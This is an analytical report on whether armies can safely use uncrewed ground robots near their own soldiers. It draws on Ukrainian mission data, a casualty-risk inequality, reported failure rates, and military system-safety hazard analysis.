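# Can Armies Safely Field Ground Robots Among Their Own Soldiers?

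## Ground robots and how close soldiers come to them

A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle or walking machine that works on land. Armies usually call it an unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV. Most of those in use today are remote-controlled; a human operator steers them over a radio, satellite or cable link while watching their camera feed. Some also have a degree of autonomy, meaning that onboard software does a task, such as following a track, without step-by-step commands. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, traces the idea back to the Schneider Crocodile, a remote-controlled vehicle that the French army deployed in the First World War. For a long time afterwards, though, the robot a soldier was likely to meet was a small one for dealing with bombs.

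In Ukraine, pilots of small explosive drones now hunt almost anything that moves near the front, so trucks and stretcher parties can rarely cross the last few kilometres. Robots increasingly make the trip instead. Whether they can do so without hurting the soldiers at the other end depends on what the robot does and how close the soldiers are at the time.

### The machines and their jobs

Bomb-disposal robots are the lightest. The American TALON weighs under 45 kg and runs on tracks. A technician can use its mechanical arm to work on a device from up to 1,200 metres away. Mine clearing requires a much heavier machine. The US Army's M160 weighs over five tonnes and moves at less than walking pace, beating the ground ahead of it with a spinning flail of chains to set off or break up buried mines.

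Ground robots are now used mostly to carry cargo. Ukraine's Varkhan carries 300 kg for up to 37 km at no more than 20 km/h, according to the maker's figures in Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. The American Hunter Wolf, which is about the size of a quad bike, can carry 2,800 lb (1,270 kg), according to Peck's *US Army seeks ‘last mile’ robot for medevac and resupply* (2026). A cargo robot fitted with a stretcher can also carry the wounded. Ukraine's MAUL, described in Thomas's *CASEVAC on the frontline* (2026), is used for casualty evacuation, or CASEVAC. American cavalry soldiers tried a large evacuation robot, the UNEX, in Lithuania in the spring of 2026. El Español's *EEUU cambia el rescate en combate* (2026) reports that the UNEX can carry 1,700 kg, cross water and climb obstacles a metre high.

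Armed robots carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher, usually on a turret. One of the best known, the Droid TW 12.7 from the Ukrainian firm DevDroid, has a 12.7 mm M2 Browning heavy machine gun. haqqin.az's *Секретное оружие ВСУ*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, describes the robot as no bigger than a lawnmower and able to cross rough ground at up to 7 km/h with its operator 25 km away.

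The same chassis can do different jobs, however. According to 24 Канал's *Українці створили бойового робота з 40-мм гранатометом, який може перевозити 400 кг*, a Ukrainian news report, a crew can remove the grenade launcher from DevDroid's six-wheeled TW-40 in a few minutes and use the vehicle to haul 400 kg of cargo. The Hunter Wolf can also be fitted with machine guns. A soldier used to walking up to the cargo version without thinking may therefore do the same with the armed version. If an assessor clears "the TW-40" without specifying the configuration, it is unclear which version has been cleared.

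### Five uses, and which of them are real

A more helpful way to sort the machines is by whether they carry a weapon and how much of the steering and aiming a human does, which gives five uses.

| Use | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unarmed and remote-controlled | Regular service, on a large scale in Ukraine |
| Unarmed and self-driving | Trials, and a claimed first combat run |
| Armed and aimed by a human | Regular service in Ukraine, mostly trials elsewhere |
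| Armed, with software that finds or tracks targets for a human to approve | Trials in the United States; makers in Ukraine claim parts of it |
| Armed and choosing its own targets | No confirmed service in Ukraine |

The top row is uncontroversial. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade has robot companies or battalions, and that simple supply runs make up the vast majority of their missions.

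Self-driving is less proven. *93% of route without operator*, a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, relays a claim by the Lava regiment, a National Guard unit, that it made the first such supply run in combat. The regiment first sent another robot along the 20-kilometre route to build a 3D model using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The cargo robot then followed the model while its cameras picked out the road, the verges and any obstacles. The operator drove for 1.4 km and the software for the rest. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says the vehicle covered nearly 20 km "without human intervention", but the regiment's own figure contradicts this. The regiment also has an interest in the result, and its claim concerns one run over ground it had mapped beforehand. Unmapped ground is harder for self-driving robots. David Filliat, a robotics professor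 interviewed in Robert's *Military ground robots* (2021), pointed out that off the road even the slightest branch can be an obstacle that the machine has to detect and evaluate, and Noone reports that vision software still struggles with the churned-up ground between the lines.

There is good evidence that armed robots aimed by humans are in service in Ukraine. The defence ministry there approved a grenade-launcher robot, the Droid NW 40, in December 2025, and has since approved others, including the machine-gun robot described in Auto24's *ЗСУ озброїли новим наземним дроном Tanchik Droid 12.7*. Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand* reports that adoption has been slow elsewhere.

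The word "autonomous" can be misleading here. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) reports that soldiers can drive the Buria, a grenade-launcher turret on a robot, "autonomously" toward Russian positions. But in the same article, an executive of the maker, Frontline Robotics, explains that two operators drive it by remote control from 20 to 50 km away. The Droid TW 12.7 is closer to the border between remote control and autonomy. Dagens' *Ukrainian drone takes out an entire Russian position* cites DevDroid's statement that artificial intelligence and a ballistic computer help the operator identify and engage targets, but it is unclear how much of the finding and tracking the software does in combat.

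An exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a clearer case of software finding targets for a human to approve. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four robots that moved and detected targets by themselves. One scouted ahead, others moved up in support, and one fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, with a human operator approving the shot. The enemy was also simulated.

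A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, identified no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and engages targets on its own, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The article dates from the spring of 2026, and the table's row on such weapons is the most likely to go out of date.

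### How near friendly soldiers come

Soldiers handle a supply robot briefly at each end of its run. Some load it in the rear, nobody goes with it, and others come out of a dugout to unload it. Soldiers also have to handle armed robots to change the battery and fill the ammunition box.

Wounded soldiers come closest to ground robots because they ride on them. *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot* (Hubina, 2025) describes a soldier whose comrades put him on a converted cargo robot, which carried him to an evacuation team. The whole route was 12 km long. At the Varkhan's top speed, 12 km takes 36 minutes, during which the passenger cannot steer and, in most cases, cannot get off. The enemy is a larger danger on the way than the robot. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports Russian drones and artillery attacking robots on these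 runs. A platoon commander quoted by UNIAN admits that the wounded do not always agree to the ride. Such evacuations are also still rare. Ground robots carry out at most 0.3% of Ukraine's medical evacuations, based on the figure in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*.

Walking beside a cargo robot is more of an American idea. The US Army's Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport project, which includes the Hunter Wolf, aims to lighten the load of infantry on foot, so the robot has to travel with them for hours, over the same ground and at the same pace. Ukrainian infantry have less occasion to walk with one. Vanguardia's *Los robots ucranianos revolucionan la guerra terrestre* describes men who spend months in bunkers hiding from drones, where the robot comes to them and then leaves.

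Soldiers also come close to robots when advancing under their covering fire. BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Using Unmanned Ground Robots That Could Change Warfare* reports that armed robots have cleared the way for Ukrainian ground troops. The epigraph of Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* gives the reasoning: "we protect our infantry, which is why the robots go to the enemy first." If the robots go first, the infantry following them end up somewhere behind or beside a moving gun.

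Often no friendly soldier is near a ground robot while it operates. The Decoder reports that Ukraine took a Russian position in 2026 using drones and ground robots but no infantry. Noone describes two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones killing a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya with no Ukrainian troops close by.

Whether a robot replaces soldiers or shares ground with them matters more to an assessor than anything about its hardware. A robot replaces soldiers on a piece of ground if none of them is within reach of its wheels or tracks, its load or its weapon while it works there. Otherwise it shares the ground with them. The best-known case of replacement also involved sharing. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps held a front-line position for 45 days with one tracked robot carrying a heavy machine gun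 (haqqin.az identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7, doing the work of three to six soldiers). "Only the UGV system was present at the position," said Mykola Zinkevych, whose unit ran it. But every 48 hours the robot drove back to a crew about 4 km behind the line to be recharged and reloaded, so soldiers came close to it about 22 times over the 45 days.

How far away a robot can hurt people also depends on its payload. A cargo robot can hurt people within a few metres, while the TW-40's grenade launcher has a range of 1.5 km. Even if an armed robot is alone in its trench, the platoon in the next trench may well be within its range. It is unclear from Zinkevych's remark whether that was the case for this robot.

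Replacing soldiers at a position with robots does not mean that an army needs fewer soldiers. Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* quotes, in Finnish, a 2025 remark by Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion: "So far we have not reduced personnel, we have reduced risk." Each robot needs a crew, and the crew still has to stand next to it.

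### Reliable, safe, trustworthy, trusted

People use these four words loosely, and the Droid TW 12.7 is a good machine on which to pull them apart.

Reliability is the probability that the robot does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. For the Droid, that could be the probability that it keeps its link, turns its turret and fires on command for the 48 hours between services, in November mud. The probability would be different on drier ground or over a longer period.

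Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injuring people, here the crew who reload the gun and the infantry nearby. A Droid with a dead battery and an empty gun is safe but useless. A Droid can also be reliable but unsafe. Suppose it completes every 48-hour stint without a fault, but its turret swings round to face forward whenever the power comes on. This harms nobody out at the position, but at the service point it could break the arm of a man bent over the ammunition box or put the muzzle in his face. A log of completed missions would not show this danger.

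Trustworthiness is how far the evidence justifies relying on the robot. A Droid might be reliable and safe but still not trustworthy, because nobody has yet collected the evidence. The 45 days provide some evidence, since the unit that ran the robot reported that one machine kept working at one position. An assessor can learn a little from that about reliability, but almost nothing about safety beside a rifle squad, because no rifle squad was there.

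Trust is how far people actually rely on a robot, whatever the evidence. A soldier who has seen the film of the 45 days may walk past the muzzle of a robot that nobody has tested with people in front of it. Trust can also be too low. A crew that a robot once frightened may insist on pulling the battery before anyone approaches, long after the maker has fixed the fault and a tester has confirmed the fix.

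### Who knows what about the robot

A small American programme brings together most of the people involved. 24 Канал's *Від розвідки до вогню* reports on the CODiAQ, a four-legged robot made by Skyborne Technologies that carries a 40 mm grenade launcher or a shotgun. A Pentagon office responsible for special operations manages and funds the $6.5 million contract for 14 robots and 28 weapon modules. The US Army's test command checked the robot's safety independently of the maker, at its Aberdeen proving ground in Maryland, and cleared it for operational tests. Live-fire training for its operators is planned for October 2026. The command both tested the robot and judged its safety, whereas in other programmes a separate authority judges safety from what the testers send it.

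The maker knows the design, the software and the faults found in bench tests, but knows much less about how a tired platoon will treat the machine. The programme office knows what it asked for and what it paid to have tested. A tester knows how one version behaved on one range. That knowledge can go out of date quickly. According to News Anyway, Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that it makes small changes to its products up to 20 times a month. The safety authority depends on the record, so it is unlikely to see a hazard that nobody thought to test for.

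Unlike these people, commanders know where their own soldiers are tonight and how badly those soldiers need the ammunition, but they seldom have a failure rate to weigh against that need. The operator knows how the robot is handling today and how good the link is, but sees only what the cameras show. The operator may be in a basement 10 km away, or as many as 50 km away with the Buria.

A soldier nearby, who may have had no part in any of this, can see the machine and hear its motors, but he cannot tell by looking whether the gun is live, whether a person or software is steering, or whether the link has just dropped. If the link has dropped, the robot will stop, wait, turn back or carry on, depending on a setting called its lost-link behaviour. The soldier will know which to expect only if someone told him beforehand.

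## The case for fielding robots, and how far use in Ukraine supports it

A robot that occasionally injures its own side can still be worth fielding if soldiers doing the same job would get hurt more often. This argument predates the war in Ukraine. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, counted saving lives as part of the "presumptive case" for battlefield robots. One example was bomb disposal. Homemade bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq since 2003. By 2007 American forces had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where the robots had dealt with 10,000 of these bombs. The report also listed serious malfunction among the risks.

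Two rescues in Ukraine show why the argument is so strong there. Isegoria's *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail* (2025), a blog post that excerpts an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a drone killing the driver of an M113 armoured vehicle on his way to a casualty. Later missions to rescue the same casualty left six more soldiers injured. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Ukrainian crews lost six ground robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre mission. At $10,000 each, the price given in the Isegoria post, the six lost robots would have cost about $60,000.

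### When a robot is the safer choice

The comparison is easiest to follow for a single job, such as getting 200 kg of ammunition to a dugout. It needs four probabilities:

- p is the chance of a casualty if soldiers make the trip.
- h is the chance that the robot injures someone on its own side.
- q is the chance that the robot fails and soldiers have to go after all.
- r is the chance of a casualty on that later trip.

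Sending the robot is safer when

h + q·r < p

The left side is the risk with the robot, which may hurt someone or fail and leave soldiers to make the trip. The right side is the risk without the robot.

Suppose, for illustration only, that p and r are both 2% and q is 30%. Then q·r is 0.6%, which leaves 1.4% for h. The unit is better off sending the robot as long as it injures its own side on fewer than 14 jobs in every 1,000. No army would tolerate a supply truck that hurt people that often in peacetime, but here not sending the robot would be worse.

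Unreliability reduces this allowance. If a cargo robot's battery dies halfway to a dugout that has run out of water, somebody may have to carry the water instead. With a robot that never failed, h could go up to 2%. A 30% failure rate lowers that limit by 0.6 percentage points, to 1.4%.

The later trip may also be more dangerous than the first would have been, because the stranded robot has drawn drones to the route or because it is now daylight. If r is 6% and the other values stay the same, q·r rises to 1.8% and h must stay below 0.2%. With r at 6%, if the robot failed more than a third of the time, soldiers would be safer making the trip themselves from the start, even if the robot never hurt anyone.

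A unit can often avoid the later trip by sending another robot, as the rescuers did for the trapped soldier. Suppose two robots in three fail to arrive, and the unit sends up to three before it sends people. If the failures are independent, all three fail about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), so the allowance for the job is again about 1.4%. But the unit now sends an average of 2.1 robots per job, and each could injure someone, so the allowance for each run is about 0.67%. The failures are probably not independent, since a drone crew that caught the first robot may well be waiting for the second.

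The value of p must also cover the whole job. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, equal to 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kg each. At 20 kg each, a 200 kg load takes ten people on foot, so p is the chance that at least one of the ten becomes a casualty. That chance is higher than for a single carrier, which favours the robot.

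The inequality leaves out the danger to the robot's crew from enemy fire. BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops* describes two soldiers rolling a robot out of a van at night, within range of Russian drones. Any such risk belongs on the left side too, as does the risk to a wounded soldier waiting for the robot. A robot's failure can lead to that soldier's death even if no rescue party sets out. One operator told the BBC that his robot hit a mine on the way to a casualty in Pokrovsk, and that a second robot, from another unit, never got there either. He still did not know whether the man had survived.

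### What Ukraine has reported

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes monthly totals of robot missions. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, gives 7,511 for January 2026, 11,028 for April and 19,969 for July. UA.News gives 25,143 for August, and the Kyiv Independent gives 31,398 for October, more than four times the January figure.

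Much of the growth came from more units taking up robots. War on the Rocks reports that the number of units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Dividing the missions by the units shows that the average unit ran about as many robot missions in May (about 61) as in January (about 64).

Nearly all of this work is transport. According to War on the Rocks, about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Tencore, which makes the widely used TERMIT cargo robot, says that only "a very small number" of its machines fight (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

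JL (2026), in *Ukraine's 3rd Corps Ran 18,000 Ground Robot Missions, Inc 600 Wounded Evacs*, reposts a report that the Third Army Corps ran more than 18,000 ground robot missions in its first year, moved 4,500 tons of cargo and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers. The cargo averages about 250 kg per mission, which is consistent with the typical load of 200 to 300 kg that the ministry gives in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

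The 600 evacuations are the most direct evidence that robots save lives, though some of those soldiers might have got out another way. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but across the whole army they carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations. The army-wide figure may include ambulance journeys far behind the front.

Supporters often cite a 30% reduction in casualties. The figure comes from a 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff, which, according to War on the Rocks, estimated that systematic use of ground robots could reduce personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* presents the 30% reduction as already achieved. A model's upper estimate is much weaker evidence than a measured fall in casualties, and no measured comparison of similar units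 with and without robots appears to be public. Robots that mostly carry supplies and wounded people can also prevent only the losses that happen on those trips or while the wounded wait, so those losses would have to make up at least 30% of the total for robots to achieve a 30% cut. That is plausible where drones attack anything that moves, but it would not be true in every war.

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has also used a 30% figure, but for the number of soldiers needed. The Lowy Institute reports his argument that units using robots well could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front. The casualty rate among the soldiers who remain could go up or down.

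Kyiv Post reports that a commander called Shorokh confirmed the story of the machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days, and gives the robot's weight as 500 to 600 kg. In the inequality, p is here the chance that at least one of the soldiers who would otherwise have held the position would have become a casualty in that time, which could be far above 2%. But this is one success, and the corps had every reason to publicise it. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes a later attack in which the Russian drones won. Kirichenko adds that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers still have to clear and hold it.

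### How often the robots fail

No national success rate or loss rate per mission appears to be public. A handful of local figures exist, and they differ enormously.

The lowest loss rate comes from a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, who told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error and one to a drone. The trade site Robot Today says that a typical cargo robot lasts seven or eight trips before something hits it or it breaks down, but it does not name a source. An officer of the 7th Corps told the BBC that in November 2025 only one robot in three, on average, reached Pokrovsk.

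The most pessimistic figure comes from a remark about a single journey. A robot took two and a half hours to carry a casualty across 1.7 km of exposed ground because its satellite link dropped every five metres. The man navigating told CEPA, "If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail."

The table puts these figures into the inequality, keeping p and r at 2% and treating every failure as one that sends soldiers out.

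| Evidence | Failure rate (q) | h must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 92nd Assault Brigade company, last 60 missions | 3% | 1.9% |
| Typical cargo robot, seven or eight trips | about 13% | 1.7% |
| Robots sent to Pokrovsk, November 2025 | 67% | 0.7% |
| Casualty run on a failing satellite link (a guess) | 95% | 0.1% |

These rates measure slightly different things. The 92nd's commander counted lost robots, which leaves out any that turned back with their cargo, while the Pokrovsk officer counted arrivals. Results also depend on place and season. Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* quotes a commander who describes mud-clogged wheels, electronics failures and unreliable first missions. By contrast, the Lowy Institute reports that one TERMIT made 18 sorties in one month and spent 88.5 hours on the move.

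The enemy also adapts, so an old failure rate may be too low. Dmytro Styranets, the chief medical officer of the Khartiia Brigade, told the Kyiv Independent (2026) that robots used to move smoothly through his sector near Kharkiv, but that Russian drones had recently begun targeting them intensely. Murdoch reports an evacuation that took four robots.

The risk to soldiers depends on how often they have to go out because a robot failed, which may be much less often than robots fail. The officer who said that one robot in three reached Pokrovsk also said that robots delivered about 90% of the supplies there. Both can be true if units keep sending robots until enough get through. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly argues that in support work such as resupply and evacuation the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, because the operator survives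 when the enemy destroys a robot.

Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia suffers more casualties when it loses ground robots, because it must then use scarce armoured vehicles or soldiers for supply. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) relays this claim, along with the ministry's count of 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled by Ukrainian drones between the start of 2026 and late November. The ministry says specialists checked video of every hit. This is q·r applied to the Russian side, though the ministry gives no figure for the extra casualties.

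The size of the Russian losses is uncertain even in Ukraine's own accounts. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 30, 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's estimate of 3,268 robots lost since February 2022. A few days earlier, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, had pointed out that the General Staff's total for the whole war was smaller than the count of over 4,000 robots hit in 2026 alone. Perhaps the larger count includes damaged robots that the General Staff leaves out.

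Ukraine does not appear to publish a matching count of its own lost robots. The Russian state agency TASS claims in *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov* that one division's drone crews destroyed more than 60 in November 2026. Even if that is true, the loss rate is unknown because nobody has said how many robots Ukraine sent into that division's sector.

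### Injuries from Ukraine's own robots

The value of h is the most important part of the inequality for working among friendly soldiers, but there seems to be no published figure for Ukraine, and even anecdotes are scarce. Particle.news' *Ukraine Deploys Upgraded TERMIT Ground Robots Across 20 Brigades*, a summary on a news aggregator, says that field commanders "note that recent UGV deployments have resulted in fatal accidents," but does not describe the accidents or give their number or causes. The deaths might have involved a robot running someone over, a weapon going off, a passenger falling from a stretcher or something else. An assessor cannot estimate h from that statement, but it is a good reason to ask the ministry for its accident records.

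The lack of reports does not show that h is zero, because units have little reason to publicise accidents with their own machines and seldom publicise failures of any kind. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026), soldiers of the 25th Brigade say that videos of successful deliveries are common but footage of damaged robots coming back is rare.

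The answer may still be reassuring for cargo robots. Ukrainian robots had completed more than 100,000 missions in 2026 by 20 August. If they had injured 30 of their own soldiers in those missions, h would have been about 0.03%, well below every limit in the table. At a p of 2%, a cargo robot would fail the test only if injuries were so common that they would be difficult to hide. But this is an inference from the number of missions, and a proper review of accident reports would be much better evidence.

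This reasoning does not extend to armed robots. Censor.NET describes the 100,000 missions as logistics and evacuation, so the count may not include armed missions. If it does, they are a small fraction, and a serious hazard in a turret could go unnoticed in an average taken mostly over deliveries of water and batteries. An assessor would need separate values of h for cargo robots and armed robots.

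### What a mission count leaves out

When the count passed 100,000, the ministry said only that each mission "potentially means Ukrainian soldiers' lives saved." If every one of October's 31,398 missions had replaced a trip with a 2% chance of a casualty, the robots would have prevented about 630 casualties that month, before subtracting any that their own failures caused. If the average chance was 0.2%, they would have prevented about 63. There is no public estimate of that chance.

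Some robot missions don't replace a soldier's trip. War on the Rocks reports that heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, so a ground robot there may replace a drone rather than a soldier. A unit with plenty of robots may also send them on extra runs that it would never have asked soldiers to make on foot, though these runs can still help the people in the dugout.

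Another problem is that Ukraine's monthly totals come from a system that rewards units for the missions they log. Units record missions in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, and each successful one earns e-points to spend on equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Marketplace. KATC (2026) reports that units can use the points to get more robots. This is a sensible way to direct robots to the units that use them well, and War on the Rocks notes that the system verifies completed sorties, which makes them harder to invent.

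But a failed mission earns nothing, so a tired crew has little reason to log it. If failed runs do end up in Delta, the public totals do not include them. October's 31,398 completed missions could have come from about 32,500 attempts if robots failed as rarely as in the 92nd Brigade's company, or from about 94,000 if they failed as often as on the way to Pokrovsk. An assessor who wants to estimate q therefore has to ask for records of every departure, including the failed ones. Calculating mean time between failures, the usual measure of a machine's reliability, also requires records of every failure and every hour of running.

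London Loves Business (2026) reports that Artan, a special operations unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, rescued 45 troops, delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies and drove its robots 4,258 km in the summer of 2026. Here too, the unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made, so readers cannot work out how often the robots failed.

### Robots instead of soldiers, and robots beside them

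Most of the Ukrainian missions took soldiers off a route, so they provide little evidence about robots that share ground with soldiers for hours. An infantry squad walking with a cargo robot still makes the trip and still faces the enemy. To justify its use, the robot has to make that trip less dangerous, for instance by carrying heavy packs so that soldiers can reach cover faster. If the robot lowers the squad's risk from p to p′, then h has to be less than p − p′. For example, if it cuts the risk from 2% to 1.8%, h must stay below 0.2%, even if the robot never breaks down. This is a seventh of the allowance in the first example, and h itself is likely to be higher because people are close to the robot for much longer.

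Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's 2026 counteroffensive near Lyman, is the main exception to robots working alone. Ryan (2026) reports that the Third Army Corps used ground robots to support infantry, breach obstacles and guard flanks as part of combined attacks. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a Ukrainian mine-clearing robot, the Zmiy, that can keep pace with an infantry assault at 4 km/h. In Vivaldi, soldiers and robots were on the battlefield together, sometimes with weapons firing, so the operation is much more relevant to an assessor than thousands more supply runs would be. The corps has released videos and a synopsis of how it used the robots, but no injury or failure rates seem to have been published.

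### Hundreds of different machines

A pooled record is also weak evidence for any one robot, because it combines many different models. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) counts about 550 Ukrainian ground robot models from 270 makers. Ukrainian officer Ivan Halenko complained in an interview it quotes: "They have different parts, different nuts and bolts, different motors, different power connectors." If all the models had shared October's missions equally, each would have made about 57. But a few popular models probably made most of them, and hundreds of others have hardly any record.

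Units then modify the robots they receive. The 92nd Brigade's robot team told CEPA that it takes about a week to adapt a newly delivered robot to frontline conditions, and that it writes its own control software because the government's version is slow to obtain. Robots of the same model may therefore respond differently to the same command in different brigades. A soldier who transfers between brigades, or an operator who borrows another unit's robot, could easily misjudge how it will respond.

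War on the Rocks takes a more favourable view and credits common standards with letting more than 200 makers supply "what increasingly functions as a single fleet." The two accounts can be reconciled, because Delta gives units a shared way to plan and track missions, which can work well even if no two robots use the same motor. Safety, however, depends more on a robot's motor and control software than on the map that displays it, so good results from one model do not show that another is safe.

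On quality, the ministry says that Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, regularly tests robots in conditions close to combat so that makers can find weaknesses and hear from soldiers. Ukraine is also setting up a UGV Competence Centre as a single point of contact for makers, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). Both should help, but neither plan mentions publishing accident or failure rates.

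### How far the argument travels

Ukrainian commanders answer doubts about the data by saying they have no real alternative. "Without that, the Ukrainian Army cannot exist now, really," a robot commander with the call sign Mathematician told News Anyway. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* puts the main value of ground robots in "reducing repeated human exposure along the most dangerous routes." The commanders' argument is a good one for those routes, where waiting for perfect records would mean sending people in the meantime. Where p is very high, a robot can fail often, and even hurt someone occasionally, and still be the better choice.

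It is a weaker reply for other routes and other armies. Operating the robots also takes people. In 2024 the analyst Samuel Bendett told Defense News that sending them out was "very manpower-intensive", partly because aerial drones had to help guide them. War on the Rocks warns that an army fighting far from home would have a harder time than Ukraine, since its spare parts, repair teams and communications would all have to travel with the robots. The robots would then fail more often, and q would rise.

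The value of p may also be far lower elsewhere. If soldiers face a 0.1% chance of a casualty on a supply run, and the robot still fails 30% of the time, h must stay below 0.07%, a twentieth of the allowance when p is 2%. A robot that was clearly worth using on the road to Pokrovsk could fail that test with the same design. On a training ground, where nobody is shooting at the soldiers, p is close to zero and the robot has almost no allowance.

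## Listing the ways a robot can injure its own side

A new machine has no accident record from which to estimate h, the chance that it injures its own side, so engineers start with a hazard analysis. They review the design and how soldiers will use it, and list every condition that could lead to an injury. They then score each condition by how severe and how likely the injury would be, and change the design until a responsible official accepts the remaining risk.

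American forces follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It is still the current edition. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the same standard with an amendment called Change 1. In the Pentagon briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition, 882F, still needed approval. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, still cited 882E.

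### Six routes to an injury

Engineers distinguish a hazard from its cause and from the accident, which they call a mishap. A turret that can turn without a command is a hazard. A chafed wire might be the cause, and the mishap would be the turret breaking somebody's arm. For each of six routes to an injury, the table gives one example of each kind of cause. The analysis of a real robot would be much longer.

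| Route | Hardware | Software | Operator | Environment | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck or crushed | Brake fails | Robot drives on after losing its link | Reverses without seeing the man behind | Robot slides down a wet bank | Jamming blocks the stop command |
| Shot | Short circuit in the firing line | Turret turns to the wrong bearing after a restart | Takes friendly soldiers for the enemy | Soft ground shifts under recoil | Intruder takes over the gun |
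| Burned or blown up | Battery cell shorts | Charger misses overheating | Loads grenades with the gun powered | Water gets into the battery | Shrapnel hits the ammunition |
| Stranded as a casualty on board | Track comes off | Control program freezes | Misjudges the battery's range | Mud stops the wheels | Mine or drone disables the robot |
| Exposed to the enemy | Worn track squeals | Radio always transmits at full power | Parks beside a dugout | Still night air carries the sound | Direction finder traces the signal |
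| Sent out to recover the robot | Motor burns out | Lost-link setting halts it in the open | Drives it into a ditch | Snow hides a crater | Drone crew watches the wreck |

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists five example mishaps as a starting point: abnormal operation, accidental firing, firing on unintended targets, damage to the robot from its own weapon, and collision. These cover the first two rows of the table well, but an assessor who used only this list could easily miss the last three rows, in which the robot may neither hit nor shoot anyone.

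A passenger also changes what counts as a safe state. The guide defines this as a state with acceptable risk for what the system is doing at the time, so an armed weapon can be safe in an attack but not in transport. If a cargo robot loses its link beside soldiers who are unloading it, stopping is probably best, but if it loses the link halfway through an evacuation, stopping leaves a wounded soldier in the open. One lost-link setting cannot suit both cases, so the hazard list needs an entry for each.

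The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) warns that designers may give an uncrewed vehicle hydraulics, compressed air or powerful radio transmitters that are dangerous close up, because they expect few people to be near it. Such designs are harder to justify on a robot that carries the wounded. The guide also says a robot sent into an unknown area may come back contaminated with chemical, biological or radiological material, which could harm whoever retrieves it.

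Jamming and seizure of control need separate entries. A jammer blocks the operator's commands, and the robot falls back on its lost-link behaviour. An intruder who seizes control sends commands that the robot accepts as genuine. Lin and colleagues were already worried about captured and hacked robots in 2008. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide lists orders from enemy operators and from other autonomous systems as concerns, and recommends that a robot act only on valid commands from whoever has authority over it. The department's directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. Friendly units could also send the wrong commands, since two units with the same radios and settings might move each other's robots by accident.

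### Scoring each hazard

The Department of Defense standard scores each hazard for severity and probability. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill any number of people or disable someone totally and permanently. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, Marginal if it could injure someone badly enough to miss at least one day of work, and Negligible if any injury would cause no missed days. The same scale covers financial losses, and a loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic.

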